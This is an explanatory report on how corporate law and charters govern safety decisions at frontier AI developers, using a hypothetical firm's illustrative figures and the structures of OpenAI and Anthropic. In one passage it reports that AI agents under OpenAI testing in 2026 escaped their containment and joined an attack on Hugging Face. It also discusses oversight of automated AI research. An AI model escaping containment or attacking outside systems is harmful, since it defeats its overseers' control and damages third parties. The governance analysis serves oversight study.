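Suppose Corvane, the hypothetical developer, has become an ordinary corporation worth $1.5 trillion. Its directors are considering whether to delay a new model. The delay would cost 5 percent of the company's value, or $75 billion, and would cut the chance of an accident that ruins the company from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. These figures are purely illustrative. The stockholders' expected gain from the lower risk is

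(0.02 − 0.005) × $1.5 trillion = $22.5 billion.

The delay costs the stockholders $75 billion, so on balance they lose $52.5 billion. (Allowing for the company being worth slightly less after the delay would change this result by less than half a billion dollars.) To break even, the delay would have to cut the risk by five percentage points, which is impossible because the risk is only 2 percent to begin with. Even eliminating it would be worth just $30 billion to them.

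The calculation leaves out harm to people other than stockholders. If Corvane is ruined, its stockholders lose their $1.5 trillion whether the accident hurts nobody outside the company or shuts down hospitals across a continent. They generally cannot lose more than they invested, so any damage beyond what the company can pay for falls on the victims, their insurers or the public.

Leo Strine makes this point about new technologies in general in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2015 that directors must make stockholder welfare their sole end. He now points out that investors in tobacco, asbestos and opioids often profited from companies that never fully paid for the harm they did. He wants to rely mainly on external regulation to make AI safe. He would also, at least at first, make companies pay for harm from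 their AI even without proof of fault, and make investors pay if the company could not. Making investors liable would give stockholders a financial reason to consider victims' losses.

McRitchie's theory would change the calculation too. Suppose the accident would also wipe $5 trillion off the value of other listed companies. Cutting its probability by 1.5 percentage points would save their owners an expected $75 billion. Investors who owned the whole market would then gain $97.5 billion from the delay, against a cost of $75 billion. Their actual cost would probably be lower, because some of Corvane's lost customers would go to rivals that the same investors owned. These investors would want the delay, but Corvane's directors have no duty to count the investors' other holdings.

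No board could know these probabilities with much confidence, and a judge applying the business judgment rule would not choose between rational estimates. If Corvane's directors believed in good faith that the delay would cut the risk from 8 percent to 2 percent, the stockholders would gain $90 billion and the delay would be worth it. It would also be worth it at the original probabilities if it cost only 1 percent of the company's value, or $15 billion. An ordinary board that wants to delay therefore has a legal problem only if it accepts estimates under which the delay would lose its stockholders money.

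### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation whose charter names at least one specific public benefit to promote. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. The legislature did not assign these weights or an order of priority.

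Section 365(b) makes a balancing decision very hard to challenge. The directors satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if they are informed and disinterested and do not reach a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This standard is about as lenient as the business judgment rule, but directors no longer have to connect everything they do to stockholder value.

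Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to the people whose interests they must weigh. If Corvane were a PBC and its model shut down a city's power supply, the residents might have a claim against the company, but they could not sue the directors for balancing their interests badly. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can bring that claim.

Suppose, then, that Corvane is a PBC and faces the same decision, and that the ruinous accident would do $10 trillion of harm to people outside the company. The delay reduces that expected harm by

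0.015 × $10 trillion = $150 billion.

Adding the stockholders' $22.5 billion brings the total benefit to $172.5 billion, well above the $75 billion cost. If the board counts a dollar of harm to an outsider the same as a dollar lost by a stockholder, the delay is worth it whenever the accident would do at least $3.5 trillion of harm to outsiders. The board could instead give more weight to its stockholders, who have trusted it with their money, or to outsiders, who never agreed to the risk.

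The public benefit in the charter may favor either choice. If that benefit is developing AI for the good of humanity, a delay reduces the chance of a catastrophe but may also postpone new medicines. Corvane's directors might also fear that a less careful rival would take the lead while they waited. They could study the $172.5 billion estimate, conclude that the reasons against delay outweigh it, and release the model. The statute would protect that decision too, provided the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not absurd.

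The statute does little to expose a board that favors profit. Under section 366, a PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include objectives, standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. But the board sets the objectives and standards, and the company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider certify the company's performance unless the charter or bylaws require it. Two years is also a long time at a frontier developer, where AI's role in building new models can change greatly within months.

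### The 2020 amendments

In 2020, Delaware made it easier for an ordinary corporation to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Until then, the change needed approval from the holders of two-thirds of the corporation's voting stock, as the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows. Delaware had also originally given stockholders who objected appraisal rights, which let them have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. The 2020 amendments removed both rules, so the change now generally needs only an ordinary majority.

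They also made it easier to stop being a PBC, which had required a two-thirds vote too. A company can now generally drop its public benefit if its board proposes it and a majority of the voting stock approves. A developer's present board may be sincere about its mission, but investors who gain control later can turn the company into an ordinary corporation unless the charter gives someone else a veto.

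Before the amendments, a PBC could put a clause in its charter under which a disinterested director's failure to balance the three interests would not count as disloyalty or bad faith for purposes of exculpation. Section 365(c) now makes this the default. Directors without a conflict of interest are therefore generally not liable for damages for failing to balance the interests, as long as the company has an exculpation clause and has not opted out of the default.

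This default may protect even deliberate neglect, which would normally be bad faith under the Disney decision. Section 365(c) applies to any failure to satisfy the balancing requirement, except where directors have a conflict of interest. It therefore appears that disinterested directors could knowingly ignore the public benefit and still pay no damages. The point is untested, however, and a stockholder might succeed in arguing that such behavior breached some other duty.

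Owning a lot of the company's stock also does not, by itself, give a director a conflict of interest. A founder with $20 billion in shares can vote on whether to delay a model and still count as disinterested, unless the holding would also create a conflict in an ordinary corporation. This rule helps AI companies, whose founders and senior staff may have most of their wealth in stock, but it also lets the people who would lose the most money from a delay help decide whether it happens.

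### Permission or obligation?

The law professor Michael Dorff and the lawyer Tyler Whitmer argue in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025) that Delaware law lets the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) "choose profit over purpose", even when a nonprofit has appointed the directors. On their reading, a PBC's directors may choose safety over profit but are not required to. Dorff and Whitmer both signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop OpenAI's proposed restructuring.

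They are right about the outcome of the board's decision, but the directors must weigh the interests before they choose. If Corvane's board released its model without asking what an accident would do to outsiders, it would not have balanced the interests, and its decision would hardly have been informed. It would lose the protection of section 365(b). A stockholder with enough shares could ask a judge to declare that the board had breached its duty, and perhaps to order it to reconsider. The judge would probably not order the model's permanent withdrawal, because an informed board could make the same choice again.

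The PBC form changes what directors can be blamed for. On the original figures, an ordinary board may release the model because this is better for its stockholders, and a PBC board may also release it after considering everyone else. But suppose the directors accept that a delay will cost their stockholders money on balance and choose it anyway to protect the public. The statute allows PBC directors to do this, while directors of an ordinary corporation would risk a claim for disloyalty, which exculpation does not cover.

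This second reading seems to describe the law better. The PBC form protects directors who want to be careful but does very little to make other directors careful. Still, directors of a PBC who put profit first cannot honestly say that the law forced them to, and employees, customers and journalists may hold them accountable for that choice even if judges do not.

The protection has limits because a PBC is still a for-profit company, and stockholders' financial interests are one of the three things its board must balance. Directors who gave those interests no weight would break the same rule as directors who ignored the public. A board that shut down a healthy business over a trivial risk might also fail the test of ordinary, sound judgment. But a delay that costs 5 percent of a company's value and greatly reduces the chance of a catastrophe is well within those limits.

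Because the form leaves so much to the board, the choice of directors and the other terms of the charter matter a great deal. Dorff and Whitmer wanted OpenAI to write the priority of its mission into the new company's charter, and OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for safety decisions. Ordinary corporations can do something similar. In McRitchie, Laster lists three ways a charter can change directors' duties: it can limit the company's purpose, limit the powers of the company or its directors, or redirect the duties themselves.

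Limiting a company's purpose in its charter could be particularly powerful. If the charter allowed the company to train frontier models only after an outside body had reviewed the safety plan, the directors would have to pursue profit within that restriction. A stockholder could ask a court to declare a training run void if it broke the rule. A PBC's directors may weigh safety against profit and choose profit, but this company's directors could not choose to skip the review unless the charter was amended. The founders would have to accept the risk that the rule is badly designed and that the company can't change it in time.

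An ordinary corporation that has not changed its charter cannot get the same protection by calling itself mission-driven. Section 368 of the Delaware Code leaves the rules for ordinary corporations as they were. It therefore weakens an argument some lawyers might make, that ordinary boards must care only about profit because otherwise nobody would need the PBC. The eBay and Revlon decisions, however, support much the same conclusion without that argument.

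### Legal forms of the leading developers

Companies can change both their legal form and the place where they are incorporated, so the table gives a date for each entry.

| Developer | Legal form | Place of incorporation | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | October 2026 |
| OpenAI (operating company) | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | October 2025 |
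| Google (parent company Alphabet) | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | 2025 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | April 2024 |
| xAI (parent company SpaceX) | Ordinary corporation | Texas | February 2026 |
| Mistral | Simplified joint-stock company | France | 2025 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two PBCs, are also the developers whose businesses depend most directly on selling frontier models. Their directors have the clearest legal permission to delay a model for the public's sake, but probably also face the most financial pressure not to. Alphabet and Meta could more easily afford a delay because of their large advertising businesses, but their directors would need to justify it by the company's long-term value.

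The legal form matters less where one person controls the votes. According to Laster, Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6 percent of Meta's equity but had majority control, because his shares carry ten votes each. Other stockholders could sue over a decision to put safety ahead of profit, but they could not replace the board against his wishes. His control would also protect a decision to put profit first.

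Delaware's cases do not bind courts in Texas or France. Even among common-law countries, statutes differ over how much directors may consider people other than shareholders. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with companies that adopt AI rather than build it, places these statutes on a scale of four models, from directors serving shareholders to directors being allowed to treat the interests of employees and other groups as part of the company's own. It also finds that employees have very little power to enforce directors' duties, even though some of these statutes mention their interests.

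## Does the mission outrank profit at OpenAI?

OpenAI's mission legally outranks profit only on safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation may normally choose profit over safety, but OpenAI's charter forbids this on safety and security issues, which it does not define. The rule remains from an older structure in which a charity's mission came before profit in everything the company did.

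### A charity with investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. *An Open Letter*, from the Not For Private Gain coalition of critics, which includes Tyler Whitmer, argues that this purpose must take priority over any wish to build AGI. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and OpenAI's directors elected their own successors.

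Donations could not pay for the research OpenAI's directors planned, so in 2019 they moved the business and its staff into a for-profit company that they controlled, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the unusual terms. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors also received a notice that the mission took precedence over profit and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation."

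OpenAI's for-profit was a limited liability company, which lets the owners set the managers' duties by contract. OpenAI's contract put the mission above all else, according to Not For Private Gain. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion for 49 percent of the company without getting a board seat. The directors were mission guardians, people with the power to put a company's mission ahead of its investors' returns. Fried and Reiter find no fiduciary duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors.

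### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman, who chaired the board, ran the business. The others were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. At noon those four directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman resigned in protest.

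The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board." According to later press reports collected by Fried and Reiter, some directors also thought he was commercializing products too hastily. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

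Microsoft learned of Altman's removal minutes before the public did. It endorsed the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors and OpenAI's senior managers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. That director was probably right about the law as it applied to OpenAI, though in an ordinary corporation the remark would be close to a confession of disloyalty.

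On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. On Wednesday the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

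The board could legally have kept Shear as interim CEO, since neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote. But it would then have governed a company of perhaps 70 people, while the other 700 continued the same research at Microsoft, where no charity had any say. That was arguably worse for the mission than reinstating Altman, so even directors who cared only about the mission had good reason to yield. The employees also had a financial reason to want him back, since they owned part of the for-profit company.

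The board publicly attributed Altman's dismissal to his lack of candor, and Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may simply have disliked him, so the affair was not purely a contest between safety and profit. They still conclude that the dismissal backfired, because Altman stayed while some of the more safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start rival companies. Some of them might have left anyway. But the episode does show that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if most of the staff can leave with him and a rich partner is ready to hire them.

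### The bargain of October 2025

Investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on profits. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, but The Fletcher School notes that the money would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business. That December, OpenAI proposed to make the business a PBC and leave the nonprofit as a minority stockholder with charitable programs to run. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

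OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The comparison below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission outranks profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full management control | None beyond a minority stockholder's | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
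| Nonprofit decides what happens to AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The Foundation owns a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Other stockholders can also remove directors, but by Fried and Reiter's account of the charter, this takes two-thirds of the votes that the Foundation does not hold, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held 27 percent of the company, and stockholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held 47 percent. If each share carries one vote, Microsoft controlled more than a third of the non-Foundation votes, so the others could not have removed a director without it.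 Investors could in principle remove a director they found too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The Foundation also has more direct power through its board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

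The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model's release and that its requests for more data had delayed other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that he recalled no pushback. Postponing one product does not threaten everyone's job and shares as Altman's dismissal did, which may be why nobody revolted. But Kolter described only delays, and the public does not know how long they lasted or what they cost. Refusing to release a model that OpenAI badly needed would be a much harder test.

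### Only the mission

The memorandum requires the PBC's charter to include a clause under which directors, on safety and security issues, must decide by the mission alone and leave out stockholders' "pecuniary interests" and everyone else's. Delaware's statement of no objection, quoted in Not For Private Gain, contains nearly the same wording. The charter's clause is equally strict, providing that the board "must solely consider the Mission." The directors must therefore put the mission first on these issues, whereas an ordinary PBC's directors are only permitted to do so.

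The clause also protects directors who obey it. They satisfy their fiduciary duties by considering only the mission, and they have no liability for doing so. A stockholder who lost billions because of a safety delay would have almost no grounds to sue. Directors who let profit influence a safety decision get no such protection. Delaware's default rule shields disinterested PBC directors from damages for failing to balance the interests. No court has considered whether that rule would cover these directors, and it may not, because they would have broken a specific term of the charter rather than the statute's balancing requirement.

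Courts also have not decided whether a charter can replace the balancing that section 365(a) requires. OpenAI's lawyers seem to have anticipated this objection, and their two arguments look reasonable. The clause is worded as a conclusion the board reached after considering the right balance, and the memorandum links it to section 141(a), which allows a charter to change how a board manages the company.

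Corvane's figures show how the clause could change a board's decision. In the earlier example, a delay cost stockholders $75 billion, while the lower risk of a ruinous accident was worth $22.5 billion to them. If the accident would also do $1 trillion of harm to outsiders, the delay saves them an expected $15 billion. An ordinary PBC board that counted every dollar equally would find $37.5 billion of benefits against $75 billion of costs, and would release the model. Under OpenAI's clause, the directors would have to ignore both the stockholders' loss and their gain. They would delay unless waiting would cost the public more than $15 billion.

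Directors can still consider money as a means to the mission. They may sincerely believe that AGI will go better for humanity if OpenAI builds it first, and that OpenAI needs revenue to do so. They could then refuse a delay because it would help a less careful rival. This is a legitimate argument about the mission, but directors who mainly cared about profit would make the same argument, and a judge would find it very hard to tell which motive was behind it.

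One of OpenAI's commitments weakens the argument. The company's published principles, called the OpenAI Charter, include a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general made the PBC adopt these principles. However, according to *Not For Private Gain*, the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the PBC's legal charter, and it is not.

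### What counts as safety and security?

Neither the memorandum nor the charter clause defines a safety or security issue. The memorandum applies the rule to issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise," and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds "and its technology." Both phrases are broad. The memorandum's one clear example is anything the Safety and Security Committee does or decides, along with the PBC board's own decisions on the same matters.

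The committee's remit is therefore important, and it starts well before a release because it covers safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment." The details are in a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board and in the contract with the PBC, neither of which is public. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never explained how it interprets "safety and security," so outsiders cannot know what the committee is entitled to approve. The coalition also regrets that the mission-only rule does not expressly cover subjects such as lobbying, where commercial interests may conflict with the mission just as sharply.

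### Would automating research count?

If OpenAI's managers proposed to let models change the software that trains their successors without human approval, the mission-only rule would very probably apply, even though the proposal involves no customers or launch. Human approval of changes to training software is a safety practice in model development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, also covers models that only its staff use. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework calls for OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches a critical level of ability in AI research. Given that rule, OpenAI would have difficulty describing the removal of human approval as a purely commercial matter.

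Events in 2026 support the broader reading. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped the closed environments meant to contain them, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its tests three days later. These decisions concerned internal work, and they were obviously about safety and security. OpenAI later paused some training and testing of a model named Astra as the model approached a critical level of hacking ability. It is not public whether the committee had any part in the June and July decisions.

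Suppose the managers ask for $20 billion of computing power so that research agents can run more experiments. This could speed up the self-improvement loop as much as removing the gate would, but it looks like a budget item, and directors who treated it as one could consider the return to stockholders. The committee could probably change that by taking up the matter, for example by asking for a review of how fast research was being automated. The board's response would then be a decision on a matter before the committee, and the directors would have to leave profit out of it. This is an inference from the wording, which no court or attorney general has yet interpreted.

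The committee's power to stop such a plan is less certain than the board's duty to ignore profit when judging it. The strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release, and letting research agents use an unreleased model may not count as a release. The committee could presumably insist on a milder measure, such as keeping the approval gate. Managers who preferred a narrow reading of the committee's power could also cite OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which deals mostly with models that outsiders use. The company wrote the framework in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules.

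### Nine people on two boards

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them are also directors of the PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. On the Foundation's board, the nine owe their duties to the charity, its mission and the public, but as PBC directors they must also weigh stockholders' returns, except on safety and security.

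The two duties coincide on safety decisions, at least on paper, because both boards may consider only the mission. They conflict over everything else, including whether something is a safety decision. If the PBC lobbied against a safety law to protect its revenue, its directors could defend this as a fair balance. As Foundation directors, the same people would have to decide whether the lobbying harmed the mission and, if it did, whether to replace the PBC directors responsible, so nine of the 11 would be judging themselves.

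The attorneys general dealt with this mainly through training. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on the duties they owe to each, taught by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The course may help a conscientious director remember which job she is doing, but it doesn't change her incentives. The compliance officer also works for the company that the Foundation is supposed to control.

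Even a director who sits only on the Foundation's board has a financial consideration to set aside. The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The money would go to charity, so a director influenced by it need not be selfish, but Not For Private Gain warns that this financial consideration could bias the committee towards speed.

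The critic Robert Weissman overstated the case at the time of the restructuring when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" on the grounds that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 board had tried to do so and failed, and Kolter has since testified to two formal delays. A fairer criticism is that the committee lacks the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization.

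### Paul Christiano and the report card

The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and observe the PBC's board meetings without a vote. In his government role, he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

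Christiano accepted a seat on OpenAI's board because he thinks the danger is close. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and stresses that these are subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. His main concern is automated research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and he estimates that this could take anywhere from several months to several years. He believes that within six months of full automation, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

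He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it considerably, by slowing development if necessary, and he asks outsiders to judge the company by behavior they can verify rather than by his presence. So at least one committee member would almost certainly treat a decision to automate more research as a safety matter. He can press the committee to take it up, but he has only one vote on the committee and none on the PBC's board.

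*OpenAI Report Card*, a website that critics published around the first anniversary of the deal, says OpenAI meets the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." The critics regard Christiano's appointment as the least OpenAI could do, and they suspect a public relations motive because it came weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. They also list directors' financial interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman and D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum, and Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner. A director with such an interest may not count as disinterested when the board votes on matters that affect that company.

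The charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is less serious than it sounds, because the directors' duties follow the purpose in the certificate of incorporation, not the mission statement on OpenAI's tax forms. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the tax-form statement six times in nine filings, and that the latest version no longer mentions safety. But the memorandum keeps the purpose in the certificate unchanged, and the mission-only rule names safety and security explicitly. The complaint that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years is more serious, because a committee of part-time directors depends on such teams for information.

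Before the report card appeared, OpenAI had addressed similar criticisms in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which told California's attorney general that an earlier petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. OpenAI describes its structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, and the Foundation presented Christiano as someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised new safeguards and a revised Preparedness Framework, slowed some of its training, and urged California to require shutdown controls and independent audits. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the company's reforms remain voluntary. The mission-only rule is binding, but outsiders can't check whether directors obeyed it in a given decision unless OpenAI discloses what they considered.

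## Who strikes the balance at Anthropic, and who can overrule them?

Anthropic's directors have only the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, whereas OpenAI's have a rule that settles what comes first on safety. A great deal therefore depends on who Anthropic's directors are. An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, but the trustees cannot tell those four how to vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders control nearly every other stockholder decision, and with enough support from employees they can also overrule the trust. Investors who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange cannot control those decisions or overrule the trust.

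### Five classes of share

Anthropic went public in November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the consumer finance site Financer. Those shares make up about 7 percent of the company and belong to one of five classes of stock, some of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
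| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote however much new stock Anthropic issues, and their actual share is higher because they also own Class A shares. According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company but has no ordinary vote.

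Extra votes for founders are common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because its founders vote as a group. Each of the seven has one vote in their jointly owned company, Founder LLC, so, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four can decide how to cast the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so public investors would gain influence this way mainly if one founder left or abstained and the other six tied.

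The founders' control also depends little on their wealth. At the end of September, each held roughly 243 million Class A shares, counting some options, according to Financial Express. Each stake was worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and the seven founders together owned around an eighth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say over the controlling vote. A founder who has given away most of their equity has less financial reason to rush out a model, but also less financial reason to run the company well.

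### The trust and its four seats

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's power to elect directors grew in stages, based on time and how much money the company had raised. In April 2026 the company announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board. That majority lasted about five weeks, until Jay Kreps, one of the directors the trust had appointed, resigned in May. The trustees had not replaced him by early October.

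That empty seat mattered because the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The board had three trust-appointed directors and three others, so the trust's appointees could not outvote him on an ordinary business decision. The trustees had the legal power to correct this at any time by filling the seat.

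Outsiders have had trouble working out which directors the trust chose. By elimination, loops concludes that the trust's three directors in October were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, thought it more likely that Anthropic had counted Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, as a trust appointee when it announced the trust's majority in April.

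The trust itself has five seats, and the trustees elect their successors for one-year terms. Four seats were filled at the time of the October filing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Trustees cannot own Anthropic shares. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings to advise on policy and safety.

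None of the four made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did, but he left Anthropic's trust in 2024 for a government job and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees were well equipped to judge foreign policy and economic disruption but less equipped to judge the risk of losing control of AI. He added that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz calls the trust a good-governance body, not an AI safety body. This matters particularly for the self-improvement loop, because a former central banker may need help identifying directors who can question an automated research program.

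The trust can do little besides choose directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, though NDTV Profit notes that they can elect and remove the directors who could. Before the offering, the charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene. To halt a release, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade a majority of the board, or replace directors until a majority agreed, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt one directly.

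### What the trustees owe and what their directors owe

The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic says the aim is to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation." The trust agreement therefore sets the trustees' duties, which are to serve that purpose. They have no duty to maximize investors' returns, but they are not supposed to ignore profit either, because the purpose includes investors' interests.

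The directors elected by the trustees owe the same duties as the other three directors. Suppose the trustees privately conclude that Anthropic should delay its next model by six months. They can make their case to the board, but a director who votes for the delay simply because the trustees want it has not used her own judgment, and a stockholder could argue that she breached her duty to the company. She has to inform herself and strike her own balance. If she honestly concludes that the model should be released on time, she has done her job, and the trustees' remedy is to remove her.

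Delaware judges generally hold directors who owe their seats to one stockholder to the same fiduciary duties as other directors. In Trados, several directors lost the protection of the business judgment rule because of their ties to investment funds. A tie to Anthropic's trust should be much less of a problem because the trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance.

The trust and Founder LLC may also have duties. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute, a controlling stockholder includes anyone who controls a majority of the general votes or has the right to choose a majority of the board. Founder LLC appears to meet the first test and the trust the second. Controlling stockholders can owe fiduciary duties when they use their power over the company, although since 2025 they do not pay damages for carelessness alone. No court has applied these rules to a pair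 of controllers like this one. The most likely dispute would be over a deal that benefited the founders personally, since the trust has no share in the profits.

### The safety committee and the scaling policy

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members. Unlike OpenAI's, it is a committee of the company's own board, so its members are directors with the usual balancing duty. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to such a committee, and the board can normally take them back or change the membership. The committee is valuable because it can spend several hours on a risk report when a full board meeting could not, but it is no check on a board majority that wants to go ahead.

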